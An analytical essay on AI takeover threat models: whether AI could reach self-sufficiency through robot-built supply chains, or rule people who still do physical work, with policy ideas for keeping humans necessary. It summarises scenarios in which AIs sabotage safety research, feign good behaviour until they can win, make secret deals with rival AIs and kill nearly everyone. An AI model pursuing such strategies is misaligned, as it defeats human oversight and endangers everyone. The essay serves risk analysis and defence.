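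Chips can be printed with simpler machines, but far more slowly. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and dnhkng reports that ASML spent 17 years and more than €6 billion developing them. A simpler alternative is to draw the pattern with beams of electrons, which is very precise. Chip makers already use this method to make the stencils for their printing machines, at roughly ten hours per stencil. A wafer holds about 100 copies of the pattern, so at that speed one layer would take 1,000 hours. An ASML machine prints about 200 wafers an hour, as many as 200,000 electron-beam machines would.

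An AI might accept that. If a wafer needed 20 such layers and yielded 30 working chips, one electron-beam machine would produce about 13 chips a year. If each chip lasted six years, one machine could keep nearly 80 running, and a thousand machines could sustain about 80,000.

But these electron-beam machines also come from very few companies and contain advanced chips themselves. A version that robots could build from scrap would be far slower. Almost every simpler method still needs something that human industry makes, such as vacuum pumps, pure chemicals or precise bearings. RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, can print many of its own plastic parts, but its users have to buy the motors and electronics.

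A smaller supply chain also needs nearly as many kinds of work as a large one. A factory that makes 1% as many chips by the same method still needs every chemical and every type of machine. ASML alone has more than 5,000 suppliers, according to dnhkng. If an AI had a 99.9% chance of replacing each of them, it would still fail to replace five on average, and would have less than a 1% chance of replacing them all. Stockpiles and substitutes could cover some of the gaps while the AI tried again.

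Sceptics add that robots built from scrap would be less precise than the ones that built them, so each generation would be worse. Precision doesn't have to decline this way, since nineteenth-century toolmakers used crude machines to build more accurate ones. But they had skilled hands and a working economy to supply them.

The best worked example of a minimal design is for energy. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, Damon Binder looks for the power system that could most quickly generate as much energy as was used to build it. He simplifies solar power until it could double in a matter of weeks, according to Epoch AI. However, the design assumes abundant robot labour and allows for decades of engineering progress, so it describes an advanced machine economy rather than one in its early stages. Epoch AI knows of no other public analysis of this kind, including for chips.

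A much simpler supply chain therefore probably exists, but an AI would need a large and capable robot workforce to set it up. If it had millions of robots that could do most manual work, it could keep going through years of slow production and failed attempts. An AI that started with only two robots and a rooftop would probably run out of working robots long before it made its first chip.

### Signs to watch for

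Cotra and Lee agree on much of what would change their minds in the next two or three years. Cotra would like to see graphs of robot hand quality and humanoid robot production. She would also like to know whether $100 million could buy an excellent hand today, since that would show whether the obstacle is a lack of knowledge or a lack of profit. If general-purpose robotics stopped improving, she would expect the robot route to take longer.

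Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, their abilities, and especially their cost and ease of repair. Large numbers of cheap, reliable robots would convince him he was wrong even if their hands were clumsy, because people could redesign equipment to suit them, for example with bigger knobs.

Cotra and Lee disagree about specialised machines. Cotra would count any kind of automation that spreads through chip making, mining and power generation as evidence for her forecast. Lee expects plenty of specialised automation but doesn't think it leads to self-sufficiency, because each machine leaves a little work for a person. If a factory cut its staff from 1,000 to 20 without using humanoid robots, Cotra would see that as support for her forecast, but Lee would not.

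Cotra suggests settling whether AI systems could keep running without people by mapping the whole production loop and counting how many people they still need. She guesses the number is in the tens of millions today. It would have to drop tenfold every two and a half years to fall from 20 million to 2,000 in ten years.

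## Taking control while people still do the physical work

AI systems that need tens of millions of people to run power stations and chip factories would endanger themselves by killing those people, but they might still be able to rule them. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while people still did key physical tasks. An AI would need a production loop that ran without people to survive human extinction, but to stay in control it would only need the people in the loop to keep working.

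### How much each route needs from the physical world

Published scenarios differ in how much equipment an AI needs before people lose control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe one that needs hardly any, which they call gradual disempowerment. People could lose control this way without any AI planning a coup. They influence governments and companies by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because these institutions can't work without them. A state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and any of them can refuse. As AI takes over human labour and judgement, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them.

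The scenario AI 2027 combines several routes to taking control. In its darker ending, a fictional American company finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research. A whistleblower tells the press, and the public is furious, but a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using the AI because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The AI then designs a successor that serves its own goals. By December 2027, this successor is advising senior politicians and military leaders, whom it has won over through ordinary but extremely skilled lobbying. AI 2027 describes this as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their own future.

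In *AI 2027*, America and China, each afraid of the other, let AI into their armed forces in 2028. They also create special economic zones where the AI plans the factories and officials waive the usual rules. Before most of the robots are built, displaced workers move to the zones for high pay and take instructions from the AI through phones and glasses. By the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month. The AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the AIs wait because they are "not in a rush" and first make sure that they can survive on their own.

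Even if production of humanoid robots doubled every year from today's level, it would take about ten years to reach a million a month. In AI 2027, it takes less than a year because superintelligent planners convert existing factories, as governments did in the Second World War. The evidence on chips, power and robot hands makes this one of the least convincing parts of the scenario, but the loss of control doesn't depend on building robots that quickly. If it took twenty years, the AI would need human workers for that long, but it could still be in charge throughout.

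An AI might also bypass industry by inventing new technology. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of this argument in a 2022 Cold Takes post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Bostrom imagined an AI so much more capable than people that it could invent weapons that were cheap, quick to build and strong enough to defeat any army. The main obstacle would probably be the need for physical experiments. A commenter at Understanding AI argues that a million fast-thinking AIs could design a rocket but would still have to test it.

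Karnofsky thinks human-level AI would be enough to take control, because there would be so many copies. He assumes that it arrives around 2036, and estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He compares them to a huge number of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He assumes that the AIs want to do this and cooperate, and asks only whether they would succeed.

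Chan and colleagues estimate a much smaller population, with millions of AI researchers running on one developer's chips. That is closer to the staff of the world's largest company than to a tenth of humanity. A population of that size would depend more on human allies and on the positions people gave it. Karnofsky expects companies and governments to give AIs such positions anyway, because letting them run vehicles, robots and weapons would be profitable. In his account, the AIs mostly behave well until they can win, as people under a hated government often do before a revolution.

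| Route | Where it appears | What it needs | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence over governments and companies | Kulveit and colleagues; AI 2027, up to the end of 2027 | Data centres that people already maintain | Institutions' reluctance to rely on AI |
| Weapons and industry that people put under AI control | AI 2027, in 2028; Karnofsky | Equipment that AI can operate | Slow adoption, and rules that require a human commander |
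| A robot economy first | AI 2027, before the AI kills people | The whole production loop | Chips, power, mines and skilled hands |
| New technology that bypasses industry | Bostrom, in Karnofsky's summary | A laboratory and materials | An unknown number of experiments |

Physical bottlenecks give the most protection against the robot route and the least against the influence route, where the delays are mostly legal and social. Licensing rules could help with the influence route by keeping officials and companies from giving power to an AI.

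### Workers who can refuse

Timothy B. Lee makes a good case that AI's dependence on people for physical work protects them. Replying to Karnofsky in a comment at Understanding AI, he imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asks how it would build an army. A large factory needs a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Skilled workers would figure out what they were building, and some would tell the government. A remote island would need a port and an airport first. Secret workshops could make small arms, but not the heavy equipment that a global war requires. Lee concludes that governments would notice and stop any such build-up long before it threatened the world.

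Lee also doubts that people would knowingly work for an AI. In his debate with Cotra, he accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society through workers with cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he doesn't think the workers would put up with it.

Workers have stopped a takeover before. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and the German government fled. A general strike cut off the city's power, water and trains, civil servants refused the rebels' orders, and the coup collapsed within five days.

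Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out this kind of resistance and describing only feedback that makes the danger worse. He expects mobilisation, counter-mobilisation and perhaps major conflict, partly because people react to what they think AI will do as well as to what it has done. The votes against data centres in November 2026 support his argument. But a town that rejects a data centre because of electricity prices doesn't gain any say over what AI does inside a ministry. AI 2027 also includes a public backlash, which comes within two votes of changing the outcome.

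Lee's argument works well against an AI that acts alone and in secret, but less well if governments want the factories, as they do in AI 2027. In that scenario, permits are no obstacle and the workers think they are defending their country. Anyone can see the robot build-up, but only people who already suspect its purpose would take it as a warning.

### Working for a ruler without knowing it

Rulers have always depended on other people's labour. Around 1900, the Indian Civil Service had about a thousand senior officials, nearly all British, in a country of some 300 million people. Indians did almost all the physical work and made up about two-thirds of the army. Many of them disliked British rule, but it lasted for decades more because most people had families to feed and it was dangerous to be the only one refusing to cooperate.

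An AI could also pay people to do the work. If it needed 20 million people at $40,000 a year, the wages would come to $800 billion, a little less than companies now spend each year on AI equipment and buildings. It wouldn't have to hire most of them. An electrician who repairs a substation works for a utility that sells power to a data centre, and has no say in how the data centre uses it. Another commenter at Understanding AI points out that software already directs the people who pick and pack orders in Amazon's warehouses. If the software's purpose changed, the workers would have no easy way to tell.

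An AI would be in a weaker position than a human ruler in some ways. People could switch it off, because it runs on chips in known buildings that need constant power. Even in AI 2027, the AI avoids an open coup in December 2027 because people could probably still shut it down. Few soldiers would knowingly fire on their neighbours for an AI, whereas a human ruler can appeal to religion, nationality or family loyalty, and shares the spoils with officers who expect to live under the same regime.

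In other ways, the comparison understates the danger. A king needs generals and ministers, who can plot against him, and his death may start a fight over the succession. An AI could use copies of itself to plan and supervise, and it wouldn't grow old. Rival AIs might not restrain it. Karnofsky argues that having many AIs with different owners doesn't protect people if the AIs would rather cooperate with each other, and in AI 2027 the American and Chinese systems secretly make a deal.

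Unlike kings, who always needed peasants, an AI could also come to depend less on workers over time. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that owners, skilled workers and labourers have needed one another throughout history, and that capable AI with humanoid robots would end this. He worries mainly that human elites would then have less reason to support public education or democracy. The same change would mean that an AI no longer had to bargain with its workers.

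How well people can protect themselves by refusing to work therefore depends on how many of them the AI still needs. An AI that needs 20 million people, many with scarce skills, must keep whole trades working in many countries, while one that needs 1,000 has to find only one willing person in eight million. Cotra says in the debate that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors matter a great deal. In her post on self-sufficiency, she expects an ambiguous period when nobody is sure how replaceable the last workers are. People might have to try a strike to find out that it no longer works.

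Meanwhile, people would also come to depend on AI. If hospitals, banks and power grids ran on it, switching it off would hurt everyone at once. A technician who has followed an AI's instructions through an earpiece for ten years may not know how to run the plant without it. Human leverage can therefore fall even if the number of workers stays the same.

### How much warning slow growth gives

Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, distinguishes two kinds of bottleneck in his Astral Codex Ten post *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Some, such as a shortage of computing power, slow AI progress itself, while others, such as the time it takes to build factories, slow AI's effect on the economy. Only the first kind delays the arrival of an AI able to take control. If only the second kind applies, a superintelligent AI could exist in a world that still looks ordinary.

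The period between capable AI and self-sufficient AI could be long. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of AI 2027, moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He counts coding as automated when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. If capable AI arrives on Kokotajlo's date, it would depend on human physical work for eight years or less by Cotra's forecast of self-sufficiency, and for nearly fifty by Lee's. An AI that can replace programmers can't necessarily take over a government, so the dangerous part of this period may be shorter.

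Extra years help if researchers use them to make AI safer, but they also mean more years of running AI that might not be safe. If the chance of losing control were 2% a year, the total risk would be 18% over ten years and 55% over forty. If safety work halved the yearly chance every five years, the totals would be 11% and 14%. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that a delay in building robots helps much less if safety doesn't improve in the meantime.

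Slow industry also delays defences that need factories or clinical trials, such as spare grid transformers and new medicines. Software attacks need neither, so a world with superhuman AI and ordinary factories could be more fragile than one in which both had improved together.

Humanoid robots are still a useful warning sign, as Lee argues, but Cotra suggests also watching for the earlier steps an AI would have to take to depend less on people if it tried to take over soon. She adds that people should put safety measures in place without waiting for AI to become self-sufficient.

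### Why GDP is a poor alarm

AI can take control without much change in GDP, so low growth could falsely reassure people who expect AI to transform the economy before it can threaten anyone. Suppose planning, intelligence and administration in government and the armed forces make up 2% of GDP, and AI takes over all of this work for free. AI would then be drafting laws, analysing intelligence and planning wars. But at σ = 0.5, with nobody changing jobs, output would rise by only about 2%, which a mild recession could hide.

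Bottlenecks make it more likely that AI takes control while people still do the physical work. Transformer's *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* divides the economy into an "intelligence" part, made up of work that people can do remotely, and a physical part, which needs bodies. The article suggests that AI may be taking over the intelligence part while the physical part remains a separate constraint. Most of governing is intelligence work. If σ is low, electricians and nurses may earn more than ever, and growth may stay at 3%, while people lose their influence over the most important decisions.

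Fast growth wouldn't be a good warning sign either. In AI 2027, GDP is already rising rapidly in December 2027, but by then it is nearly too late, and the boom makes people trust the AI more. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that growth can hide a loss of influence, because people getting richer may not notice that their consent matters less. Better measures would include the number of official decisions that no person checks, weapons that can fire without a human order, and people the production loop still needs.

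### Keeping people necessary

If AI's dependence on human labor protects people, governments could try to preserve it. In the discussion at Understanding AI, one reader proposes banning robots with human-level dexterity, so that computers would always need people to maintain them. Another would allow repair robots but require an operator on site, who might control up to ten of them. The same reader would let only officers control military robots. The table compares these ideas with similar ones for power and chips.

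| What people keep | What it protects | How soon refusal would work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who can disconnect data centres from power | The ability to switch AI off | Minutes to days, depending on backup power | Low |
| Essential jobs in chip factories | A delay before AI is self-sufficient | Years, because existing chips keep working | High if it slows chip production |
| Human orders for the use of weapons | Soldiers' ability to refuse | At once | Low for nuclear weapons, high for fast defences such as interceptors |
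| All dexterous work, by banning capable robots | Workers' leverage throughout the production loop | Days to months, as equipment fails | Very high |

Keeping human workers in the electric power sector offers the most protection against AI takeover for the money. America has roughly 40,000 power-plant operators and grid dispatchers. At $150,000 each, keeping all of them would cost $6 billion a year, about 0.02% of GDP. A ban on dexterous robots would cost far more. In the earlier example, where 30% of the economy is closed to automation, the loss after twenty years is about 90% of potential output. One reader accepts that the cost of a ban would be huge but thinks it may be worth paying. Another replies that making AI share human goals would cost less, if it can be done.

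The rule of one operator for every ten robots is a compromise. If each robot did one person's work and every current worker became an operator, physical output could grow tenfold before the rule began to limit it. That would take nearly nine years even at 30% growth a year. But each operator would give the AI ten times as much labour as one worker does now, so the AI would need a tenth as many willing people to take control.

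Competition would put pressure on all of these rules, especially the expensive ones. If one country keeps a rule and grows 10% a year while a rival drops it and grows 20%, the rival's economy becomes 2.4 times as large relative to the first within ten years. In his interview, Lifland describes the fear that a country that doesn't put AI in charge will lose to one that does. Carvalho likewise expects geopolitical rivalry to lead to lighter rules for AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues treat limits on AI as costly stopgaps that may buy time but become harder to keep as the advantages of breaking them grow.

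Rules last longer when rivals can check that others are keeping them. The reader who proposed the robot ban argues that inspectors could recognise a dexterous robot more easily than they could detect a hidden internet connection in one. Rules also have a better chance when they require little sacrifice. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That pledge required neither side to give up much, but it included no inspections.

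A human role can also become a formality long before anyone abolishes it. In the AI 2027 scenario, officials still approve important decisions by 2028, but they almost always accept the AI's recommendations. A grid operator protects people only if they can tell when something is wrong without asking the AI, and know how to keep hospitals running after disconnecting the AI.
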